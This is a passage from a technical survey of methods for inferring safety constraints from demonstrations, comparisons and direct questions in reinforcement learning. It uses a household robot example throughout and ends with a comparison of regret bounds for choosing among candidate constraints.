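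The filter on return would help the robot. A trip through the yard earns 5, while the owner's trips earn 8, so the method discards it and never collects evidence that the yard is off limits. A trip across the carpet earns 10, so avoiding the carpet remains a possible constraint.

The distance $d_r$ is difficult to choose. A distance of zero would make the method treat almost every state outside the demonstrations as forbidden, and a high value would make it miss real constraints. For a walking robot with 18 state variables, Peng and Billard set the distance by assuming that about 80% of the states visited by an unconstrained agent were forbidden. Making that estimate requires the designer to already know a good deal about the constraint.

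In one experiment, a robot arm's speed limit had to be inferred from 30 demonstrations. The learned policy exceeded the true limit in 3.5% of steps, compared with 28.1% for the maximum-entropy method. In another, the arm had to reach a target without hitting tall cylinders, and ten demonstrations were available. Peng and Billard tried controlling the arm either with reinforcement learning or by redirecting its velocity near forbidden regions.

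| Cylinder task | Reinforcement learning | Redirected velocity |
|---|---|---|
| Share of truly forbidden space that the method found | 94.2% | 99.9% |
| Share of the space marked forbidden that truly was | 47.6% | 42.1% |
| Steps that broke the true constraint | 0.47% | 0.15% |

The policies were almost always safe, but more than half of the space the method prohibited was harmless. A method can have low violation rates and still learn an over-inclusive constraint, even if it uses only high-return trajectories as evidence.

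### Methods from 2026

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, question whether the agent needs an explicit constraint at all. Their method, SafeQIL, builds caution into the agent's estimates of future reward. They argue that multiplying permissions over a whole trajectory is too strict, because one doubtful step makes the entire episode count as unsafe and the agent never learns how to get back to safety.

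SafeQIL trains a network to estimate the probability $\phi(s)$ that a state resembles those in the demonstrations. In familiar states, the agent learns from the ordinary reward. In unfamiliar ones, it receives $\log\phi(s)$ instead, a penalty that grows as the state becomes less familiar. The method also pushes the estimated value of an action in an unfamiliar state down to that of a step taken from the most similar demonstrated state. This keeps an unexplored shortcut from appearing much better than what the demonstrator did, but the agent can still learn to return from it to familiar states.

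For the tests, people steered simulated robots with a keyboard to produce 40 demonstrations for each of four tasks. The robots had to reach goals among hazards, circle within boundaries, press buttons or push an object. The table gives the average safety cost per episode, followed by the reward, over three random seeds. The "Imitation" method learns only to resemble the demonstrations.

| Task | SafeQIL | Variational | Imitation | No constraint | Human |
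|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 34; 5.3 | 63; 21.9 | 45; 7.2 | 49; 27.5 | 0; 11.4 |
| Circle | 29; 27.1 | 5; 26.3 | 34; 11.9 | 392; 58.8 | 0; 24.3 |
| Button | 70; −3.8 | 35; −14.1 | 98; 0.1 | 299; 19.5 | 0; 14.1 |
| Push | 57; −0.6 | 56; −9.1 | 88; 0.8 | 245; 1.5 | 0; 7.5 |

SafeQIL lowered the cost in every task, by 30% to 93%, compared with the same algorithm without constraints. Its average cost was also lower than that of Anwar and colleagues' method in every task, under both settings tried. The variational method did better in the circle task but did very badly when it had to press buttons or push objects. In the goal task it did no better than its underlying algorithm without constraints, which had a cost of 57 to 61.

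None of the methods came close to the people, who had no safety costs and still made progress in all four tasks. Some differences are also uncertain because there were only three seeds. For example, SafeQIL's average safety cost in the button task was 70, with a standard deviation of 73. In the goal task, removing the cap on unfamiliar actions lowered the average cost to 29 but raised the standard deviation from 3 to 14. The cap may make training more consistent without making the agent safer on average.

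SafeQIL produces a policy and a measure of familiarity, but no rule a designer could inspect or compare with a list of candidates. It also treats unfamiliar states as probably unsafe, so it keeps a weaker preference for forbidding what nobody demonstrated.

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) returns to an explicit list of forbidden states and allows demonstrators to have different preferences. Its example is drivers who are bound by the same speed limits but disagree about whether to take the fastest or the prettiest route. Earlier methods usually assume one known reward, so they could mistake a difference in preference for a constraint.

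The method assumes that the demonstrations come from $K$ groups with different rewards, without labels showing who belongs to which. The probability of a demonstration is

$$P(\xi \mid C) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\, \frac{e^{R_k(\xi)}}{Z(C, k)}$$

if $C$ allows it, and zero otherwise. Here $p_k$ is the share of group $k$, $R_k$ is its reward and $Z(C,k)$ is the sum of $e^{R_k}$ over the allowed trajectories. The method estimates how likely each demonstration is to come from each group, updates the groups' rewards to match, and then adds forbidden states with the greedy procedure of Scobee and Sastry. It repeats these steps until the estimates settle. A state can join the list only if no demonstrator from any group has visited it.

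Demonstrations from people with different tastes can help identify the constraint. If a gardener who loves the yard also drives the robot, the demonstrations will soon include the yard, which rules out C3. The owner, who finds the yard unattractive, might have needed 62 trips to provide the same evidence.

Shah and colleagues tested the method on a 6-by-6 grid with 20 demonstrations, half from an agent that preferred grass and half from one that preferred rocks. Water was forbidden to both. The method found the water tiles, but it also marked as forbidden several ordinary tiles that neither agent had visited. Shah and colleagues attribute these errors to the limited coverage of the demonstrations. Two agents with different preferences covered more of the grid than one would have, but they still missed tiles that appealed to neither.

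## What demonstrations leave undecided and what further evidence can settle

A constraint is identifiable from a kind of evidence if enough of that evidence would distinguish it from every other candidate. Demonstrations from an owner who always takes the best permitted route don't identify the robot's rule, because the owner crosses the tiles every time whether the rule is C1 or C3.

*Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (2023) calls constraint learning ill-posed because many sets of constraints can describe the same trajectories. For the robot, the choice between C1 and C3 matters only if somebody blocks the tiles.

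In general, a perfect optimiser's demonstrations can show that a route is forbidden only if it would have earned more reward than the route taken, as the carpet would have. The demonstrator has to take a route for the demonstrations to show that it is allowed.

### A prohibition or a low reward

So far the robot has known what each route is worth to the owner. If it doesn't, the missing carpet trips could also mean that the owner has no rule about the carpet but dislikes driving on it, so that the route is worth 0 instead of 10. With $\beta = 1$, this owner would cross the carpet about once in 3,130 trips and take the tiles 95.2% of the time, compared with 95.3% under C1. The robot would need thousands of demonstrations to notice the difference.

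The two explanations imply different behaviour when the rewards change. If an urgent delivery adds 20 points to the carpet route, an owner who dislikes crossing the carpet will cross it, but an owner who forbids it won't.

Gaurav and colleagues assume a known reward because, they say, it is hard to tell whether someone is obeying a constraint, maximising a reward or doing both. Liu and colleagues report that this assumption is the usual way to make the constraint identifiable. The robot can treat the missing carpet trips as evidence of a constraint only because it takes the reward as known. If it believes the carpet is worth 10 to the owner when the true value is 0, it will infer a prohibition that doesn't exist, and more demonstrations will only make it more confident.

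### States from which failure is unavoidable

A car heading for a tree at high speed may be too close to avoid it by braking or steering. Careful drivers never get into that position, so their demonstrations include neither it nor the collision. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that constraint learning therefore tends to recover a larger set than the designer may expect, containing the states from which failure is unavoidable as well as the failures themselves.

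They distinguish the failure set $\mathcal F$, the states in which the agent has already failed, from its backward reachable tube, the states from which it can no longer be sure of avoiding failure:

$$\mathrm{BRT}(\mathcal F) = \{s : \text{whatever the agent does, some disturbance leads from } s \text{ into } \mathcal F\}.$$

A disturbance is anything outside the agent's control, such as wind or friction. The failure set is part of the tube. For an expert with any performance measure $P$, they prove that

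$$\arg\max_{\pi\ \text{avoids}\ \mathcal F} P(\pi) \;=\; \arg\max_{\pi\ \text{avoids}\ \mathrm{BRT}(\mathcal F)} P(\pi).$$

A policy that never fails must stay out of the tube, because entering it leads to failure, and a policy that stays out of the tube never fails, because the tube contains the failure set. The two rules, avoiding failure and avoiding the tube, therefore allow the same policies, and the same policies are best under both. So we can't tell from safe demonstrations which rule the expert had in mind.

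A second theorem shows that an ideal learning algorithm would infer the tube by marking the states that an agent trained without constraints visits and an expert who obeys the rule never does. The theorem assumes that both act with some randomness and that the classifier separating their states is perfect. But with few demonstrations, the algorithm would also mark safe states that the expert happened not to visit.

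The tube depends on what the demonstrator's robot can do, so a constraint learned on one robot may not suit another. Suppose a heavy robot needs two metres to stop from full speed and a light one needs half a metre. If the owner demonstrates with the heavy robot, the learned constraint forbids being on the carpet and also rolling towards it at full speed from less than two metres away. The light robot could still stop in time from anywhere beyond half a metre, so the constraint is over-inclusive for it.

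A constraint learned on the light robot forbids only the carpet and the last half metre before it. A heavy robot that plans its whole route under this constraint still stays off the carpet, because the constraint forbids it. But a program that checks only whether the robot's current state is allowed will intervene too late to keep the heavy robot off the carpet. Anwar and colleagues successfully transferred a constraint between simulated robots, but it was a simple limit on position, for which stopping distance may matter little.

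For the robot that produced the demonstrations, the tube can be more useful than the failure set. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) uses the tube to train a safety filter, a program that changes a controller's actions as little as possible to keep the system safe. The filter has to act before failure becomes unavoidable, so it needs the tube's boundary. In four simulated tasks, including a car and a quadrotor, the filter outperformed two earlier methods and did about as well as one trained with the true safety labels.

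Yang and Sibai assume that the expert follows a known controller unless safety requires otherwise. If the expert departs from that controller for any other reason, the method can wrongly infer that the states the expert skipped are forbidden. This is the same problem as confusing reward with prohibition, except that the controller takes the place of the reward.

### Demonstrations of several tasks under one constraint

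A kitchen robot should not break plates, whether it is making toast or washing up. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) uses demonstrations of different tasks to identify which actions demonstrators avoid because of a shared constraint. It assumes that all the tasks have the same constraint and environment but different, known rewards.

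For $K$ tasks, let $\pi_i^{\text{exp}}$ be the expert's policy in task $i$ and $\pi_i$ the agent's. Writing $V_i(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ in task $i$ and $J_c(\pi)$ for its expected total cost, the problem is

$$\max_{c \in \mathcal F_c}\ \min_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K}\ \max_{\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_K > 0}\ \sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big\{V_i(\pi_i^{\text{exp}}) - V_i(\pi_i) + \lambda_i\big[J_c(\pi_i) - J_c(\pi_i^{\text{exp}})\big]\Big\}.$$

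Here $\mathcal F_c$ is the candidate set, a class of cost functions, and $\lambda_i$ is the penalty per unit of cost in task $i$. For a given cost function $c$, the agent looks for the policy that earns the most in each task, and the penalty rises as long as that policy costs more than the expert's. The outer maximisation then changes $c$ to put a high cost on what the agent does and the expert doesn't. The algorithm alternates between these two steps. With one task, it can end up forbidding everything the expert didn't do. With several tasks, a single $c$ has to fit them all, so it can't forbid anything an expert did in any of them.

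Suppose the owner sometimes waters the garden on the way, which makes the yard worth 12 on those trips, while the carpet is still worth 10 and the tiles 8. On a watering trip, an owner who optimises perfectly goes through the yard if C1 is the true rule and keeps to the tiles if C3 is, so one such trip rules out one of the two. Even if the owner is as erratic as in the earlier examples, a watering trip over the tiles favours C3 over C1 by 56 to 1.

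One demonstration of a second task is therefore enough to separate C1 from C3, whichever is true, if the robot knows the reward for that task, the same rule applies to both tasks, and the second task gives the owner a reason to use the yard. If the yard gave less reward than the tiles in every task, a perfect optimiser would behave the same under C1 and C3, even over a hundred tasks.

Kim and colleagues' main guarantee, which they prove for a single task, applies to the learned policy and does not ensure that the algorithm identifies the true constraint. If the candidate set contains the true constraint, one of the cost functions the algorithm generates leads to a policy that earns at least as much reward as the expert. That policy's true cost exceeds the expert's by at most an error that shrinks towards zero with more rounds of training. The expert must be safe but need not be optimal.

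They also give far more demanding conditions for recovering the constraint itself. There must be as many distinct expert policies as state-action pairs, with none a mixture of the others. For the film simulator of Mu and colleagues, that would mean 3,125 different experts. Each expert must also use every action at least occasionally while staying exactly at the limit. An owner who never crosses the carpet doesn't meet this condition, so the result doesn't cover outright prohibitions.

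Kim and colleagues call exact recovery of the true constraint a "red herring" in realistic problems. In their simulated control tasks, they recovered it in some cases after restricting the candidates to simple functions. They report that with neural network constraints, the agents matched the experts' safety and reward, which an agent can do without learning the true constraint.

In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018), Chou, Berenson and Ozay had already pooled several tasks to look for one constraint they shared. They also allowed demonstrations whose return fell short of the best by a limited amount.

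### Safe sets when the reward is unknown

A robot that doesn't know why its owner chose each route can still rely on the owner's trips having been safe. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) restrict the agent to mixtures of the demonstrated behaviours and treat everything else as unsafe, rather than inferring what is forbidden.

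The method summarises each policy by the average amounts of certain features it accumulates, such as metres driven on each surface. If $f(\pi_1), \dots, f(\pi_k)$ are the summaries of the demonstrated policies, the safe set is

$$\left\{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j f(\pi_j) \;:\; w_j \ge 0,\ \sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j = 1\right\}.$$

If the true cost is a weighted sum of the features, and every demonstrated policy keeps its average cost within the limit, then every mixture of those policies does too. This conclusion doesn't depend on the reward, so it holds whether the owner avoids the carpet because of a rule or out of dislike.

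If all the demonstrations stay on the tiles, the safe set contains only the tiles, and the robot behaves as it would under C3. If anyone who knows the rule then drives through the yard, for whatever reason, the set grows to include the yard and the robot behaves as it would under C1. The method therefore errs on the side of safety and needs a trip through the yard to correct this. Without one, the robot can't tell whether the yard is forbidden or nobody has needed to cross it.

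Kim and colleagues object that an agent limited to replaying old behaviour may do very badly on a new task. *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* gives the set's convex shape as the reason the method was unsuitable for the paper's test environments. Suppose the demonstrators pass an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right the other half, and the only feature is sideways position. Their average position is in the middle, so the set would include a policy that drives straight into the obstacle. This case violates the guarantee's assumption, because the cost of a collision isn't proportional to sideways position.

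### Learning without unsafe data

Many methods that infer constraints from demonstrations let the agent try out its current policy, which may break the true rule before the agent has learned it. Others use a fixed dataset, but that dataset usually has to include unsafe behaviour. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, use safe demonstrations alone and generate the violations inside a learned model. Their method has four steps:

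1. Train a model of how the environment responds to actions, using only the demonstrations.
2. Take a short stretch of a demonstration, alter its actions slightly at random, and predict the result with the model. Repeat this many times.
3. Keep the altered versions with a higher predicted return than the original, including an estimate of the rewards still to come.
4. Train a neural network to give these versions a positive cost on average, and the demonstrated steps a cost of zero or less.

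Zhang and colleagues prove that if the demonstration is the best one the rule allows, any altered version that truly earns more reward must break the rule somewhere. Their proof assumes exact predictions and a known reward. They don't expect these conditions to hold exactly in practice, so they treat a higher predicted return as a sign of a violation, not as proof.

The training objective also includes a term based on the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which describe the optimum of a constrained problem. If a small change to the demonstration would raise the return, either the physics of the system or the constraint must prevent that change. The term penalises a cost function when neither the physics nor the constraint it defines would do so.

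In four simulated mazes, Zhang and colleagues compared the area each method marked as forbidden with the true one. They divided the overlap between the two areas by the total area covered by either, so a perfect match scores 1. The new method averaged 0.707, compared with 0.425 for ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learns from potentially unsafe data. For every method, they marked the 15% of positions with the highest learned cost as forbidden. The scores therefore show that the new method locates the forbidden area better, but not that it can estimate the area's size.

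In five simulated robot tasks, agents trained with the new constraints broke the true rule 34.6% to 96.8% less often than agents trained with ICSDICE. The new method learned its constraints from 50,000 steps of expert behaviour, while ICSDICE also had 200,000 steps from other policies. On one four-legged robot, violations fell from 87.5 to 2.8 per 1,000 steps, and the average return fell from 1,257 to 1,130.

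If the designer already knows the form of the constraint, a related procedure can estimate one unknown number in it from a single expert trajectory. For two robots with a position limit of −3, it estimated the limit as −2.98 for one and −2.05 for the other. Zhang and colleagues link the larger error to demonstrations that fitted the optimality conditions less well.

Like Peng and Billard's filter on return, this approach treats the carpet as suspect but not the yard, provided the altered trips reach the carpet, which small changes to a trip over the tiles might not do. It would leave the yard open even if C3 were the true rule, so although it avoids the likelihood method's preference for C3, it gives the robot no evidence that the yard is allowed.

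It could also mistake a habit for a rule, as the method of Gaurav and colleagues could.

### Comparisons between trajectories

A person can judge two trips without driving either of them, so comparisons can cover routes that no demonstrator would take. Most methods use the Bradley–Terry model, in which someone prefers trajectory $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ with probability

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{e^{u(\tau_1)}}{e^{u(\tau_1)} + e^{u(\tau_2)}},$$

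where $u$ is the value the person places on a trajectory. Suppose this value is the return minus 20 if the trip breaks the rule.

Asking the owner to compare the yard with the carpet separates C1 from C3 far better than asking them to compare the tiles with the yard. Under C1, the yard is worth 5 and the carpet −10, so the owner almost certainly prefers the yard. Under C3, both trips break the rule, and the carpet is better by 5 points. A preference for the yard over the carpet therefore favours C1 by about 150 to 1. In the other comparison, the owner would nearly always prefer the tiles under either rule, and that answer favours C3 by a factor of only 1.05, the same as one more demonstration.

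One well-chosen comparison is therefore enough, and the robot can show the trips in simulation without touching the carpet. This works only if the owner regards a violation as worse than a moderate loss of return. If breaking the rule subtracted only 3 points, the owner would probably prefer the trip across the carpet under both rules.

*Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) reduces the work of comparing trajectories by having a person sort them into groups, such as good, bad and very bad. Each trajectory then counts as preferred to every trajectory in a worse group, so in one test three groups of 60 trajectories gave 10,800 comparisons. The method assumes that the ordinary reward is known, and estimates which features carry a penalty and how large each penalty is. It produces a posterior over constraints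 without training a new policy for every candidate.

The new method was tested against that of Gaurav and colleagues on two simulated robots, each with a hidden limit on how far forward it could go. Its average squared errors in locating the limit were 0.07 and 0.20, compared with 69.7 and 103.4 for the other method. However, the new method had 100 trajectories labelled good and 100 labelled bad, while the other had 200 good ones, some of which contained unlabelled violations. Much of the improvement may come from having labelled violations. The new method was also six to seven times faster.

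Rankings don't show how much worse one group is than another. Papadimitriou and Brown found that their method correctly estimated the severity of two violations only when a person gave it extra guidance, for example that the gap between the bad and very bad groups was about four times the gap between the good and bad groups.

For constraints on average cost, this weakness can make the learned rule too loose. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, point out that accidents tend to come in series. A robot that has hit one obstacle is more likely to hit another, so a few episodes have very high costs. A model trained to rank trajectories can rank those episodes correctly and still underestimate their cost. The agent's average cost can then exceed the limit even though the estimated average is within it.

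Their method combines comparisons with a label for each trajectory that says whether it was safe. The learned cost $\hat C(\tau)$ should be at most 0 for safe trajectories, but for unsafe ones the method aims for values above a margin $\delta$ instead of just above 0. The corresponding training loss for one trajectory is

$$\begin{cases}\log\left(1+e^{\hat C(\tau)}\right) & \text{if the label is safe,}\\[4pt] \log\left(1+e^{\delta-\hat C(\tau)}\right) & \text{if the label is unsafe.}\end{cases}$$

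Another term in the loss rewards variation in the learned costs, which helps the agent distinguish better policies from worse ones. The method first learns from stored comparisons. During training, it collects small batches of new labels and adjusts $\delta$ until the predicted share of unsafe trajectories matches the labelled share.

The table shows results from three navigation tasks, averaged over five random seeds. Each entry gives the true cost followed by the return. "Ranking model" is the Bradley–Terry approach without the margin, and "binary costs" is an earlier preference-based method that classifies behaviour only as safe or unsafe.

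| Task (cost limit) | True cost known | Li and colleagues | Ranking model | Binary costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (20) | 20.7; 23.5 | 18.5; 23.4 | 27.0; 24.3 | 8.2; 5.8 |
| Push (35) | 36.2; 4.8 | 34.9; 3.2 | 41.9; 4.1 | 20.1; 1.1 |
| Button (40) | 38.3; 9.0 | 37.5; 8.7 | 50.8; 9.0 | 4.3; −2.0 |

The ranking model learned constraints that were too loose, and the binary method learned ones that were too strict. The new method's average cost was below the limit in all six robot tasks that Li and colleagues tried, including three not shown here. The ranking model's average cost exceeded the limit in five.

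Li and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to a locally optimal policy under the constraint it has learned, but they don't prove that this constraint matches the true one. They also prove that a positive margin raises the estimated cost of unsafe trajectories, but the proof doesn't establish which margin is right. With a margin of 2 instead of 1, the agents became too cautious. The method also assumes that people never make mistakes in their comparisons or labels.

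### Preferences from a crowd

People with different goals may share a safety rule, much as Kim and colleagues' experts do. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, study comparisons from many users when nobody has recorded what each user wanted. They assume that each user's reward is the sum of a personal part and a shared penalty of $K$ for anything unsafe. If

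$$K > 2L \max |r_{\text{user}}|,$$

where $L$ is the number of steps in a trajectory and $r_{\text{user}}$ is the personal part, every user prefers every safe trajectory to every unsafe one. Lin and Brown prove that a single reward model trained on unlimited comparisons then ranks all safe trajectories above all unsafe ones. For the robot, with one decision and returns of up to 10, the penalty would have to exceed 20.

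However, the converse isn't true, because users may all prefer one trajectory to another for reasons unrelated to safety. If everyone in the household finds the yard slower than the tiles, they will all prefer the tiles, whether or not the yard is forbidden. As with several tasks, their preferences are evidence that the yard is forbidden only if at least one of them would otherwise like to use it.

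A single reward model also learns the users' personal goals. Lin and Brown prove that once one group contributes a large enough share of the comparisons, the model's ranking matches that group's. Suppose the owner prefers the tiles to the yard, a gardener prefers the yard to the tiles, and both put the carpet last. If the owner supplies more than two thirds of the comparisons, the learned ranking is guaranteed to match the owner's. Adding this model to the reward for a new task would push the robot towards the tiles even when the task called for the yard.

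Lin and Brown instead train a policy for each group of users that their method detects in the data. For a new task, the agent chooses among these policies at each step to maximise only the new task's reward. If all of the policies are safe, so is any combination of them. The method doesn't produce an explicit constraint, and the agent can do only what some group of users wanted.

The researchers tested two versions of the new method in six simulated environments, with artificial users who ranked trajectories by the true rewards. The two versions had average safety costs of 3% and 2% of that of an agent that ignored safety, and they earned 93% and 92% as much reward as an agent trained with the true safety signal. Adding the learned reward to the task reward with equal weights gave a safety cost of 5% and a reward of 82%, measured against the same baselines. When one group supplied ten times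 as many comparisons as the others, the new method's results changed by less than 2 percentage points on average, while the combined reward's results worsened by at least 10 points. Safety worsened when the researchers reversed some of the comparisons at random.

### Asking about the rule directly

The robot could also ask the owner, "May I cross the yard?" The correct answer is yes under C1 and no under C3, regardless of the return from the yard. Suppose the robot has seen one demonstration over the tiles and the owner answers correctly nine times out of ten. A "yes" then raises the probability of C1 from 46% to 81% and lowers that of C3 from 48% to 9%. Waiting for the owner to use the yard could have taken 62 trips.

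Asking the owner also avoids confusing reward with prohibition, as long as the owner understands that the question is about permission. An owner who dislikes crossing the carpet but would allow it could still answer "no" to "Would you cross the carpet?" Repeating a question helps only if the errors in the answers are independent. An owner who thinks "the yard" means the flower beds will give the same wrong answer every time.

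Asking for a particular demonstration can serve the same purpose. Kim and colleagues mention work on learning rewards by Amin and colleagues (2017), in which the agent may choose the task or question the expert. The robot could ask the owner to demonstrate the watering, which would separate C1 from C3 in one trip. That takes more of the owner's time than answering yes or no, but the owner doesn't have to put the rule into words.

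Questions take up someone's time, so the robot should ask only when the answer could change what it does. Papadimitriou and Brown suggest choosing questions based on the posterior over constraints and how serious each violation would be. After one demonstration, the carpet has a 5.7% chance of being allowed, and crossing it would gain 2 points, so asking about it is worth at most 0.11 points per trip. The robot can wait to ask about the yard until somebody blocks the tiles, provided the owner will be there to answer.

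## How the number of candidates affects learning

A longer list of candidates is more likely to contain the correct constraint, but it also gives the agent more to rule out. How much more experience the agent needs depends on the kind of evidence. An agent that compares candidates by return needs additional experience for nearly every one it tries, whereas an owner's answer to one question can rule out half the list.

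### Five candidates against thirteen

Mu and colleagues varied the number of candidates in an appendix to their 2022 paper on constraint sampling. In the simulated algebra course, CSRL normally chose among 13 prerequisite charts. They also ran it with two different sets of five charts. CSRL did better than with all 13 when the five included the best chart, and worse when they didn't.

To benefit from this result, a designer has to know which charts to leave out. Someone who picked five of the 13 at random would include the best one only 38% of the time. The extra charts also didn't slow learning much. With all 13, CSRL reached 90% of the top return 430 episodes later than a learner that had the best chart from the start, so a shorter list could have saved at most about that many episodes. Learning with no chart took 16,000 episodes.

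The experiment can't show how the harm to learning grows with the number of candidates, because it used only two set sizes. Removing eight charts changed the mix of candidates as well as their number, and those eight may have been unusually distracting. Separating the two effects would require drawing many random sets of different sizes, including the best candidate in every set, and repeating this in several simulators.

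### The penalty in Theorem 2

The second theorem in the same paper puts a figure on the cost per candidate when learners don't share data. After $h$ episodes, the average return differs from the best long-run return $\mu^*$ by at most

$$|\delta_h| + \frac{2R_{\max}(K-1)}{h}\left(\left[\frac{2z(h)}{\Delta}\right]^{1/\eta} + 2c_f + 1\right).$$

Here $\delta_h$ is the shortfall that remains because even the good learners are still improving, $R_{\max}$ is the largest one-step reward, and $K$ is the number of candidates. $\Delta$ is the smallest gap in long-run return between the best learner and a worse one. The exploration bonus is again $z(h)/n^\eta$, and the constant $c_f$ depends on how reliably the base algorithm learns.

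Going from five candidates to 13 raises $K-1$ from 4 to 12, which triples the second term. A smaller gap also makes the bound worse. For UCRL, the base learner in the film experiment, $\eta$ is 2/5, so halving the gap multiplies the gap-dependent part by about 5.7.

An agent that mistakenly picks a near-duplicate of the best candidate earns almost the same return in practice. The bound still implies a large loss, because it assumes that every wrong choice loses an amount set by the largest possible reward instead of the actual gap. The effect of a large gap is easier to confirm. Mu and colleagues built a version of their HIV simulator in which the best restriction was much better than the rest, and an upper confidence bound algorithm found it quickly even without elimination.

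The constant makes the bound useless for predicting episode counts. For UCRL,

$$c_f \approx 10.59\left(34\,D\,S\sqrt{A\,H^{6/5}}\right)^{10},$$

where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $H$ the length of an episode. The diameter $D$ measures how many steps the agent needs, on average, to get from one state to another in the hardest case. With the film simulator's 625 states and 5 actions, a horizon of 100 and a diameter of 1, $c_f$ is about $6 \times 10^{59}$. With 13 candidates, the penalty would fall below $R_{\max}$ only after about $3 \times 10^{61}$ episodes. CSRL actually reached 97% of the top return in 14,400.

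A diameter of 1 is also too small. The film simulator's state records the last four recommendations, so replacing all of them takes four steps, and a diameter of 4 makes the constant a million times larger. The tenth power appears because the derivation replaces a logarithm in UCRL's regret bound with a fifth root, which is simpler to handle but makes the bound much looser. The theorem shows that the penalty rises in proportion to $K-1$, but it shows little else about real training runs.

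### Regret bound balancing

Another way to limit the total loss is to cap each candidate's share. *Regret Bound Balancing and Elimination for Model Selection in Bandits and RL* (Pacchiano, Dann and colleagues, 2020) assumes that each learner $i$ comes with a claimed bound $R_i(n)$ on its regret after $n$ episodes, but the claim may be false. In each episode, the method runs the learner with the smallest $R_i(n_i)$, where $n_i$ is the number of episodes learner $i$ has run so far.

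This keeps the claimed regrets of all active learners within 1 of each other. If every claim is true, the total regret of $M$ learners after $T$ episodes is at most about

$$\sum_{i=1}^{M} R_i(n_i) \;\approx\; M \min_i R_i(n_i) \;\le\; M \min_i R_i(T).$$

The factor $M$ arises because each learner may lose about as much as the best one does.

Suppose the robot's rules are only advice and returns are divided by 10. The learner under C0 has a regret bound of $\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ episodes while it masters the carpet. The learner under C1 always takes the tiles and loses 0.2 per episode, so its bound is $0.2n$. When C0's learner has run 10,000 episodes, C1's learner has run 500, and both bounds are 100. Each further candidate like C1 adds another 500 episodes and up to 100 more in losses, so the total loss is at most 500 with five candidates and 1,300 with 13.

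Normally the designer doesn't know which claims are true. A designer who hopes that C1 allows the best policy might claim $\sqrt{n}$ for its learner too. The method therefore removes learner $i$ if, for some other active learner $j$,

$$\frac{U_i}{n_i} + \frac{R_i(n_i)}{n_i} + m_i \;<\; \frac{U_j}{n_j} - m_j.$$

Here $U_i$ is the total return learner $i$ has collected, and $m_i$ is a margin for chance that shrinks as episodes accumulate. If learner $i$'s claim were true, the best possible average return would be at most the left side. Learner $j$'s results show that it is at least the right side. If the right side is larger than the left, the claim must be false. With high probability, the test never removes a learner whose claim is true.

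In the example, C1's learner averages 0.8. After each learner has run for 100 episodes, the average loss under C1's claim is at most 0.1, so the best possible average would be at most 0.9. If C0's claim is true, its learner averages at least 0.9 by then. Soon afterwards, C0's average exceeds the maximum implied by C1's claim and the method drops C1, although the margins for chance would delay this in practice.

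When the claimed bounds have the form $d_i\sqrt{n}$, the total regret is of the order of

$$\left(M + d_*\sqrt{B}\right)d_*\sqrt{T},$$

where $d_*$ is the coefficient of the best learner with a true claim and $B$ is the number of learners with false ones. The guarantee improves if each learner with a false claim loses at least a fixed amount per episode. It is then of the order of $M d_*\sqrt{T}$, plus a term that hardly grows with $T$. Pacchiano and colleagues give the example of a learner whose restricted class of policies leaves out the best one, which is what happens under a bad policy restriction.

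The method depends on the claimed coefficients being reasonable. *Learning Rate-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that if they are too high, balancing may overuse poor learners. D³RB does not need claimed coefficients.

### Corralling and later guarantees

Corralling, which Agarwal and colleagues introduced in 2017, has a similar guarantee. It picks learners at random and shifts the probabilities towards those that do well. It also divides each reward by the probability of the choice that produced it, so the learners must still work when their rewards vary widely. Its regret is of the order of $\sqrt{MT} + M R_*(T)$, where $R_*(T)$ is the regret bound of the best learner. The designer needs to know $R_*(T)$ to set how fast the probabilities change, but usually doesn't.

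The table compares the guarantees, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Method | Total regret | What the designer must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Corralling (2017) | $\sqrt{MT} + M R_*(T)$ | The best learner's regret bound |
| Balancing with elimination (2020) | $(M + d_*\sqrt{B})\,d_*\sqrt{T}$ | A claimed bound for each learner, at least one of them true |
| D³RB (2024) | $M d_*\sqrt{T} + d_*^2\sqrt{MT}$ | No regret bounds |
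| Bayesian selection (2026) | $M d_*\sqrt{T} + \sqrt{MT}$ | A correct prior |

The last row shows the bandit method of Afshar and colleagues. It improves on D³RB by removing $d_*^2$ from the second term, but the first term still grows in proportion to $M$. Afshar and Pacchiano called this growth a barrier to choosing among many learners. In December 2025 they described achieving a milder dependence on $M$ as an open problem for reinforcement learning. However, Kassraie and colleagues had studied the question for a simpler class of bandits in 2024.

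Under D³RB, adding candidates reduces the best learner's share of training episodes. Each learner's share is proportional to $1/d_i^2$, where the coefficient $d_i$ is its regret divided by the square root of its number of episodes. If the best learner has a coefficient of 1 and each of the others has a coefficient of 4, the best learner gets 80% of the episodes with five candidates and 57% with 13. If a learner's regret grows by a fixed amount per episode, its coefficient keeps rising and its share falls over time.

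Part of the increase in regret arises because the candidates are still learning. When each candidate is a fixed choice of action, the regret of Afshar and colleagues' method grows with $\sqrt{M}$, so going from five to 13 candidates multiplies it by 1.6 instead of 2.6.

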